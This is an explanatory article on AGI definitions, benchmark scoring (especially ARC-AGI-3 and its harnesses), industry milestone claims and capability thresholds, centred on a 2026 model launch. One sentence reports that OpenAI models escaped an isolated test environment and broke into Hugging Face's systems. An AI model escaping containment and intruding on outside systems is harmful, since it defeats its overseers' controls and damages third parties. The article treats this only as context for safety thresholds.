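# Do AGI benchmarks measure anything useful? The dispute over milestones, economic measures and safety thresholds

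## What AGI, benchmarks and milestones mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers and companies have never agreed on a more exact definition. To track progress, they compare AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks have AGI in their names, and their makers offer the scores as evidence of how general a system's ability is, or how far the system still is from AGI. By 2026 people in the industry were arguing over whether these benchmarks measure anything useful, and over what anyone should do differently when a company says that AGI has arrived.

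Events in early September 2026 show most of the difficulty. On September 3 the American company OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to measure the gap between current AI and human-level AGI. The foundation reported the same figure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and praised the result, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That weekend Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

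Astra scored close to the maximum on an AGI test. The foundation that made the test said this did not show AGI, but two industry leaders said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The two leaders and the foundation may still agree about what Astra can do.

### Three definitions

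OpenAI's charter defines AGI by comparison with people at work. ARC Prize defines it by how fast a system learns. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), written by a large group of researchers that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, bases its definition on human psychology and compares the machine with one educated person.

| Whose definition | To count as AGI, a system must | Yardstick |
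|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | be highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | People doing paid work |
| ARC Prize | "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" | A person meeting something new |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | One adult sitting a battery of cognitive tests |

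Only Hendrycks and colleagues turn their definition directly into a number. They take ten broad abilities, among them reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of mental test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. In October 2025 they put GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

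That zero matters more than its one-tenth weight in the score suggests. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a plain average lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

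A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a model drafts contracts, keeps accounts and writes software better than most professionals, but only because its developers trained it on an enormous number of examples of each task. It could satisfy OpenAI's charter but would fail ARC Prize's definition, because people learn a new job from far fewer examples. A system that matched but did not exceed a well-educated adult on all ten abilities would be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues. It would still fall short of the charter's definition, because an ordinary educated adult does not outperform surgeons at surgery or tax lawyers at tax law. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and say that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. They use the term Replacement AI for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than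 people.

Memory is a less hypothetical case. Astra can keep written notes as it works and search its earlier sessions. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that whether a system remembers through its internal weights or through a scratchpad is a detail, so long as it learns and adapts to its user. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably disagree. They class very long inputs and external search as "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. Both sides could agree that a model had finished a job and still disagree about whether it has the ability in question.

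OpenAI, which wrote the charter, does not keep to one definition either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work or autonomy. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used this wording to explain Brockman's claim.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived with the first large language models. Agüera y Arcas, quoted in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. On this view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Answers to when AGI arrived therefore range from "several years ago" to "not yet", and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions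 of AGI rather than different views of what the machines can do.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A percentage on a benchmark depends on a series of choices by the people who built the test. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a good example because the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains each choice.

Each game runs on a grid of coloured squares and comes without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. To score an AI system on a level, the baseline is divided by the system's number of actions and the result is squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count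 for more, and the final score is the average over all the games. In a game of five levels, a system that matches the human baseline on the first three and then gets stuck earns 40%.

The squaring is a judgement call. Without it, a system that took twice as many actions as people would score 50% instead of 25%. The foundation wanted a steep penalty for wasted actions, which is reasonable in a test of learning efficiency, but the score is therefore not the share of puzzles solved. The leading models, which scored below 1% in March 2026, could still have finished some levels by using far more actions than people. Astra's 99.9% means that it completed practically everything in about as many actions as the human baseline or fewer, not that it has 99.9% of human intelligence.

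The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The 99.9% score came from the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The launch announcement reported only the higher score. According to a footnote, OpenAI had changed two settings to match real-world use and had not aimed them at this benchmark.

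Both numbers are valid: the Standard result is better for comparing companies on equal terms, while the other is more relevant to a customer who will use the model with its maker's own memory features. A score becomes misleading when the harness contains the answer. In early trials, the foundation found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand. On a different game it scored 0.0% either way, so much of the 97.1% presumably reflected the researchers' work.

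A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 ancestor of ARC-AGI-3, is already saturated. The five models with a score in OpenAI's launch table all fall between 97.5% and 98.5%. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, the same five models range from 17.4% to 41.4%, with Astra at the top. OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 as well. That is true in the harness OpenAI used, but Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which left plenty of room for improvement. Even when a benchmark is saturated, the ability it tests may still have room to improve.

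The gap between 99.9% on unfamiliar games and 41.4% on office automation is a reason not to judge whether a system is AGI by any single result. It does not settle whether Astra meets the charter's definition, because one benchmark covers a small part of paid work and OpenAI's table has no human score to compare with the 41.4%.

### Two ways for a test to be good

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. For the written theory test that learner drivers take, it depends on whether a high mark shows that the learner knows the rules of the road or only that she memorised the answers. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts something outside the test, such as whether people with high marks go on to have fewer crashes. A test can have one kind of validity without the other. A theory test might measure knowledge of road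 signs perfectly and still predict crashes poorly, if most crashes come from speeding and tiredness.

AI benchmarks raise a similar worry about memorised answers. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes leading models had in effect practised for its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times over. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's private number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how many points that familiarity added.

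The foundation claims that ARC-AGI-1 pinpointed the arrival of AI models that reason step by step when no other benchmark did, and that these models went on to make AI coding tools a commercial success. That may well be right, but it is the test-makers' own account, after the fact, of a single turning point. To establish predictive validity, someone would have to compare scores with later results across many systems and kinds of work. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, say outright that their AGI score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

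### Label, milestone, score, threshold

Much of the public argument runs together four things that the Astra launch happened to deliver within a few days.

The label is the word AGI, with whatever definition the speaker has in mind. A milestone is a point at which someone declares that AGI, or a stage towards it, has been reached. Brockman's remark was a vague milestone. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". A benchmark score, such as the 99.9%, is a measurement under stated conditions, so other people can repeat it or dispute it. That is hard to do with a declaration that doesn't define AGI.

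A capability threshold is a level of a specified ability that obliges a developer to take a stated action once a model reaches it. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities sets one for hacking. As the company explained before launching Astra, a model is at the Critical level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach that level, and the company responded by tightening its safeguards against misuse and its internal security. The threshold does not refer to AGI. OpenAI based its judgement partly on benchmark scores, including Astra's 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but also had experts probe what the model could do against hardened browsers and operating systems.

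OpenAI's charter instead ties an action to the AGI label. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter suggests as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of success within two years. There is no agreed test for AGI, and it is unclear whose estimate would count, so an outsider would struggle to say whether the condition had been met. People could also argue about what counts as "many" systems or "hardened" targets in the hacking threshold, but an expert could at least test the ability it describes.

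Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI could gain dangerous abilities, such as running sophisticated cyberattacks or engineering a pandemic pathogen, before or after AGI arrives.

There are four positions in this dispute. Some people would drop AGI milestones altogether and look at productive work and profit instead. Others hold that general ability is real and that researchers can and should test for it directly. A third group would rather test AI on the work people get paid for, and a fourth says that safety planning needs capability thresholds whether or not people keep using the term AGI. Many people hold more than one of these views. The positions differ on three questions. The first is whether the scores measure general ability or skill at a particular kind of test with a particular harness. The second is what the scores predict, above all whether a better score means more useful work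 and faster growth. The third is which decisions, if any, a score should trigger, and for whom.

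## Why some industry leaders call AGI milestones senseless

On Nvidia's quarterly call with stock analysts on August 26, 2026, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked Huang about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. Reitzes had heard that it was going very well at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI might reach AGI by the end of the year. He asked how that would affect demand for Nvidia's chips.

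Huang answered that demand would climb further, according to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia has about 40,000 employees, and Huang expects it to run 400,000 or even 4 million AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. He said agents already improve themselves in a loose way, because after each run they update a file of notes on how to do the job better. He concluded that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI" and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point".

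Huang said three things matter more for the industry: AI now does productive and useful work, the tokens it generates are profitable, and with more computing power, companies could generate more tokens and make more profit. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and AI companies bill for them.

Huang was criticizing milestones rather than testing in general. He named no benchmark, and earlier on the same call Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had quoted benchmark results to show how fast the company's new chips are. His phrase "AGI for many tasks" is also strange, because in the original sense of the term a system can't have AGI at some tasks and not at others. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the name in the early 2000s to colleagues who wanted to distinguish broad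 systems from software that could do only one narrow thing.

### Executives who dislike the term

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had complained about AGI claims eighteen months before Huang did. On a podcast in February 2025, he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and asked for economic growth of 5 to 10% a year instead (The Decoder, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*). At a venture capital firm's annual meeting, he said AGI will have arrived when, for example, "the developed world is growing at 10%". GeekWire (2025) reported the remark and noted that the US economy had grown by 2.8% in 2024. Nadella's formula is still an AGI milestone, but it relies on national economic statistics instead of laboratory results, so the company that built the system doesn't decide whether it has been met.

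Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, has called AGI a "marketing move" and would rather measure how long agents can reliably run real tasks. This resembles a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time, although a business would presumably want a much higher success rate. Mensch had earlier raised an objection that nobody can test, telling the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in AGI either, as Fortune (2024) reported.

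Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years before founding his own company, objects to the word "general" in AGI, which he calls "nonsense". He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at the problems that evolution and upbringing prepared them for, and they overlook the vast number of problems they can't imagine. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. This disagreement matters little for measuring AI, because the definitions from OpenAI, ARC Prize and Hendrycks and colleagues all compare machines with people and could drop the word "general" without any other change. LeCun himself wants to build machines with human-level intelligence.

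Some of the people closest to building AGI also dislike the word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg around January 2025 that AGI "has become a very sloppy term". In the same month he wrote on his blog that the company was sure it knew how to build AGI, as the term is usually understood. Kahn quotes both remarks. Altman has not given up the term. *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI expected to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI.

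Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has consistently objected to the term AGI, though he still uses a milestone. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called AGI an imprecise term with too much science fiction attached to it, and used "powerful AI" instead. He called AGI a marketing term in January 2025, and still used "powerful AI" a year later in *The Adolescence of Technology*. By this he means roughly a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks, and he has made forecasts of when it might arrive.

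Brockman still uses the label, though cautiously. At Astra's launch, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, Axios reported. The company did not officially call Astra AGI, according to Android Authority.

### A term without an agreed meaning

The most common complaint about the term AGI is that it means whatever the speaker wants, and its history supports this. Kahn traces the term to 1997, when Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used it for systems that could rival the human brain and take over practically any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Hardly anyone noticed. Legg came up with the same term independently a few years later. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who adopted Legg's suggestion for a book, required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", among other things. By 2025,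 Legg defined AGI without that requirement, as an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people typically can. Kahn asks which things and which people this definition refers to.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that this vagueness harms the research itself. One trap they describe is an "illusion of consensus". Researchers who all say they are working towards AGI assume they share a goal, so they skip the argument about what they should build and for whom. Another is "generality debt", in which a developer puts off hard decisions about what a system is for by saying it will do everything. They want researchers to name specific goals, pursue several of them, and let more people help choose them.

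Many useful words lack precise boundaries, though. No biological change makes a person an adult at 18, but the law uses that age and anyone can check it. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly chose ten abilities and gave each a weight. Researchers who dislike those choices can still repeat the measurement. The complaint that AGI has no clear meaning therefore counts heavily against someone who announces AGI without defining it, but much less against someone who defines it first.

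Even a stated definition can be interpreted loosely, as Huang showed in March 2026. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, according to Fridman's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. "I think we've achieved AGI." He gave the hypothetical example of an app that a few billion people use for 50 cents each before it goes out of business. Huang said this would count because Fridman "didn't say forever". He then said the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero.

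Few researchers would accept Fridman's definition, but it let anyone check the claim by asking for evidence that the company existed. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg in September that such a business remains "a hypothetical" until somebody builds one with AI.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, a good deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI arrived, and press reports at the time said that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when that had happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through its later versions and points out that the first was difficult because companies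 signing a contract need something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's charter.

In 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion in OpenAI. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under this agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit requirement as an addition to the older test of outperforming people at work.

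A profit figure is easier to check than intelligence, but it has little to do with generality. A company could earn $100 billion from one narrow product, and a fully general system would earn nothing if its makers gave it away. The reported wording also referred to systems with the *ability* to generate the profit, which people could still dispute before any money came in. OpenAI was far from earning that much. It reportedly told investors that it took in $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and burned through $8 billion of cash, according to Kahn.

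In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would also last only until AGI, but it would have access to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had not published a definition of AGI for the panel to apply, any criteria or the names of its members.

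The panel never had to rule on Astra. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but on April 27 they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's announcement (2026) does not mention AGI, and Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. Under the October terms, an official declaration of AGI would have sent the question to the panel. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months after the April announcement, apparently neither company owed the other anything as a result.

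OpenAI and Microsoft had good lawyers and a strong reason to settle what AGI meant. They tried a charter, a profit target and a panel, and ended up with calendar dates and a cap. This is decent evidence that AGI makes a poor trigger for a contract. But the April deal also lets OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and the companies may have dropped the clause as part of that bargain, not because they had lost faith in the concept. OpenAI also stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so they might have fought over a much clearer trigger too.

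### No single moment of arrival

AI systems are far better than most people at some things and worse than average at others. Researchers at Google DeepMind call this a "jagged" profile, and even people who say AGI is here accept it. Brockman told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Windows Central reported that Altman had expected the milestone to pass quickly, with surprisingly little effect on society.

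Huang took the idea further at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, in September 2026. Asked whether the AGI moment had come, he said he thought it had. He said a self-driving car doesn't need to make him an omelette as long as it can drive, and that it has a tenth as many accidents as human drivers. According to the Chinese-language account *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), he concluded that the car is already superintelligent within that narrow field. It may well be, but Legg and Goertzel wanted the term AGI to exclude exactly this kind of ability.

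AGI can have an arrival date even if progress is uneven. If AI matched a well-educated adult at reasoning in 2025, at vision in 2027 and at memory in 2030, AGI would arrive in 2030 by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, when the last ability caught up. But 2030 might not be a very important year, because employers and criminals would already have had five years to use the reasoning.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that declaring AGI would not help a company or a government decide what to do, under either of two definitions. If AGI means that a system has certain abilities, they say, its arrival may have little immediate effect, because businesses take years or decades to reorganise around a new technology. If it means that AI has transformed the economy, people will be able to recognise it only in hindsight.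 They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had immediate effects that anyone could see.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case against AGI as a milestone is strong when applied to the economy, but it does not carry over to every threshold. It works less well for abilities that can do damage before anyone has adopted them. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios recalled in its report on Astra. The models could do this without businesses reorganising first. The danger depended on how good they were at hacking, whether or not they were AGI, and a developer can set a capability threshold for that skill.

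### Companies that mark their own exams

Nadella's phrase covers two complaints, that companies announce their own milestones and that they hack benchmarks to do so. In September 2026 the milestone claims were separate from the benchmark result, since Brockman and Huang cited no benchmark and ARC Prize would not call its own result AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made the same distinction on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the ARC-AGI result impressive but, despite the benchmark's name, no proof of AGI. For him the key question was how robust the underlying ability would be, and he expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

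The possibility that developers will game benchmarks is a reason to have someone else judge the results, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. Independent organisations can write the tasks, keep some of them secret and publish the conditions of each test. Similarly, if pupils could write and mark their own exams, most schools would bring in an outside examiner before they gave up on exams. How much developers actually game benchmarks is a question for evidence.

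Financial measures can be manipulated too. By August 2026 Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs, which buy its chips. It expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from labs that it supports with its own balance sheet. Kress acknowledged on the Nvidia call that some people would call this circular financing, but said the company sees it differently because the labs have proven technology and rapidly growing numbers of customers. She may be right, but part of the rise in chip sales still reflects Nvidia's support for its own customers, so chip sales are not a clean measure of how useful AI has become. The main attraction of Nadella's test is that the developed world's growth rate is hard to fake.

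### Results for users

Huang, Nadella and Mensch would all rather focus on what AI does for the people who use it. That is reasonable from a customer's point of view. A hospital that buys software to read scans wants accurate readings, whether or not the software counts as AGI. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* is more sceptical but reaches a similar view, that how people use today's imperfect AI matters far more than whether it qualifies as intelligent.

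Huang's example is radiology. He told Fridman that computer vision became superhuman around 2020, and that AI researchers had predicted the end of the profession but the number of radiologists grew. He argues that reading scans is only one task in a job whose purpose is to diagnose disease, and that hospitals that read scans faster can treat more patients and so need more radiologists. Huang gave no figures, and one profession doesn't settle the matter. But if his account is roughly right, a milestone in ability was a poor predictor of what would happen to jobs.

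"Profitable tokens" are different because the profit belongs to the seller. Huang said on the August call that an agent needs perhaps 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI directly, depending on the problem. Much of that may be useful work, but an agent also produces tokens when it tries an approach that fails, and the customer may have to pay for them. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move some old playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Those hours don't appear in anyone's revenue, but Mensch's measure would account for them if "reliably" means without supervision.

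Economic results also come late. If the developed world ever grows at 10% a year because of AI, the change that governments wanted to prepare for will already have happened. Growth might also stay low for years even if AI is highly capable, because of regulation, electricity shortages or managers who don't know how to use it. Tests of ability have many faults, but developers can run them before anyone uses the product. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing when it judged that the model might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking, a risk that sales figures could not have revealed.

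### Huang's conflict of interest

Eleven days after calling AGI milestones senseless, Huang declared that AGI had arrived. In his September 6 post, he praised Astra and said that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Roytburg reported that Huang had deleted an earlier version that put the number used in training at 300,000. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. In *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026), TechSpot compared the March and September declarations with the August remark and wrote that both declarations sounded like attempts to sell more chips.

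Nvidia's financial incentive is large. Data centres brought in $89 billion of its $96 billion revenue in the quarter that Huang was discussing in August. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. Nvidia estimates its revenue opportunity at $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, depending on the generation of chip, so this one customer could bring in about $300 billion to $480 billion over several years.

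Huang's statements do not quite contradict each other, because a person can believe that AGI is already here and also think it senseless, "at this point", to keep waiting for it. But Huang has used a different standard nearly every time. In March the standard was a billion-dollar company, a definition that came from Fridman, although later reports credited it to Huang. In August it was "many tasks", and at the All-In Summit it was driving a car. The September post included a chip count but no definition. Huang's opinion on whether AGI has arrived therefore deserves very little weight.

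Huang's financial interest doesn't explain why he would call milestones senseless, however, because Nvidia can sell chips with either message. It can tell customers that AGI has arrived and they need chips to run it, or that AGI doesn't matter and they need chips to produce more profitable tokens.

Other people in the dispute also have interests, which don't all favor the same position. When Nadella mocked self-declared AGI in February 2025, Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared AGI. The Decoder adds that his emphasis on growth suits Microsoft's cloud business, which depends on many industries adopting AI. Mensch was asking Europe for light regulation when he dismissed AGI in 2024, as Fortune noted. Huang has made the same kind of accusation. On September 10 he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because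 the industry was "getting ready to launch some products", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). But a motive isn't enough to refute a claim, and Huang's own claims are open to the same objection.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who unlike Huang don't sell chips, argue that a declaration of AGI gives nobody anything to act on. Readers can check each step of their reasoning, so the case against AGI milestones doesn't depend on trusting Huang. Huang presents his claims about money as facts, but mostly asks listeners to trust him. Near the end of the August call, he said he had heard "the other day" that investors in AI data centres were earning back their capital in less than a year. That would be remarkable for buildings that cost around $50 billion each, and the claim needs figures from someone other than the company that supplies the chips.

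## The case for testing general ability directly

Some researchers agree with Huang that a bare announcement of AGI is worth little, but conclude that somebody should measure general ability properly. They think generality is a real property that systems have to different degrees. In their view, a test of learning something new can reveal it, but skill on familiar tasks does not, because the system may have practised them. Businesses also have a reason to care. A company that tries an AI system on last year's invoices learns how well it handles similar ones, but would also like to know how quickly the system will adjust when the tax rules change, and how many mistakes it will make first.

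### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, a software engineer who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, set out the theory behind the foundation's tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any single task with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. Go programs became superhuman by playing millions of games against themselves, but they would have had to train from scratch to learn draughts.

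Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. Suppose Anna and Ben get the same mark in a Spanish exam. Anna had 50 lessons and grew up speaking only English, while Ben had 500 lessons and an Italian mother. They are equally skilled at Spanish, but by Chollet's definition Anna showed more intelligence in learning it.

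To compare people and machines this way, a tester has to control what each already knows. Chollet's puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals.

There is decent evidence that machines can have familiar skills without being able to cope with novelty. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that more data and computing power raised language models' scores on other tests for years without making them good at ARC-AGI-1. Models that don't reason step by step still did badly on it in March 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar gap using a different method, giving GPT-4 eight points out of ten for general knowledge and none for on-the-spot reasoning.

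The foundation goes further and argues that even reasoning models can automate work only in fields where they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowing the field. This contrast seems too sharp, because people also reason much better about things they know. A good lawyer, for example, may be bad at diagnosing a broken boiler.

### Inside an ARC-AGI-3 game

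ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 handmade games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

In one game, with the code name cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to reproduce a pattern shown at the top left, but nobody tells the player any of this. The game draws on all four abilities that the foundation wants to test:

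- Exploration: the player presses keys to find out what they do.
- Modelling: the player works out a general rule, such as that the container's position decides which side gets painted.
- Goal-setting: the player guesses that the pattern in the corner is the thing to copy.
- Planning and execution: the player chooses an order of turns and dips, and corrects it if the result looks wrong.

Eight of the 11 people who tried the ARC-AGI-3 game cd82 finished it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two facts, and it scored zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 160 replays, found that the most common failure was of this kind, where the models saw what an action did but missed the rule. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game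 Breakout. In a third game, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then got stuck on the next level, where that idea no longer worked. These are mistakes a player makes when it hasn't learned the game, which is some evidence for ARC Prize's interpretation of the low scores.

The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. They used no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. To check that two games were really different, they tested whether a single program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Apart from the easy opening levels, they aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries. A trial competition in 2025 had shown why this mattered, as the research group Tufa Labs won it with 12.58% by using a small network that predicted which moves would change the screen and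 then trying a great many of them.

Only 25 of the games are public. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 for its own competition. The commercial models run on their makers' servers, so the makers have to promise not to keep the data, and the foundation accepts that some of it may leak. One of its safeguards is to watch the gap between public and semi-private scores. The gap is harder to interpret because *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games easier, while the foundation calls them harder in its testing policy.

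### The human baseline

The foundation brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and paid them about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. Nobody told them the games were for testing AI. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, and later accounts round the figure to 500.

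The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people finished each one. Its table for the 25 public games records 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. Two of the 14 people who tried the game bp35 finished it, compared with all ten who tried r11l. A typical person would therefore solve well under 100% of the games.

To score an AI system, let *h* be the baseline number of actions for a level and *a* the number the system took. The score for that level is

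$$S=\min\left\{1.15,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right\}$$

Suppose the baseline on the fourth level of a five-level game is 30 actions and the system takes 40. Then *h*/*a* is 0.75, and the system's score for the level is the square of that, 56.25%. The levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15, so the fourth level counts for 4/15 of the game and adds 15 percentage points to the game's score. Matching the baseline would have added 26.7 points.

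*Memento 3* (2026), a paper about an agent that plays these games, writes the formula this way. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level to score 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the maximum. Because the cap is above 100%, a system can make up for one inefficient level with several efficient ones, though no game can score above 100%.

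Only moves count as actions, so the *Memento 3* agent can write a program that imitates the game and rehearse inside it without adding to its count. Counting only moves is defensible because Chollet's definition is about how much experience a learner needs, but the score leaves out most of the cost of the system's computing.

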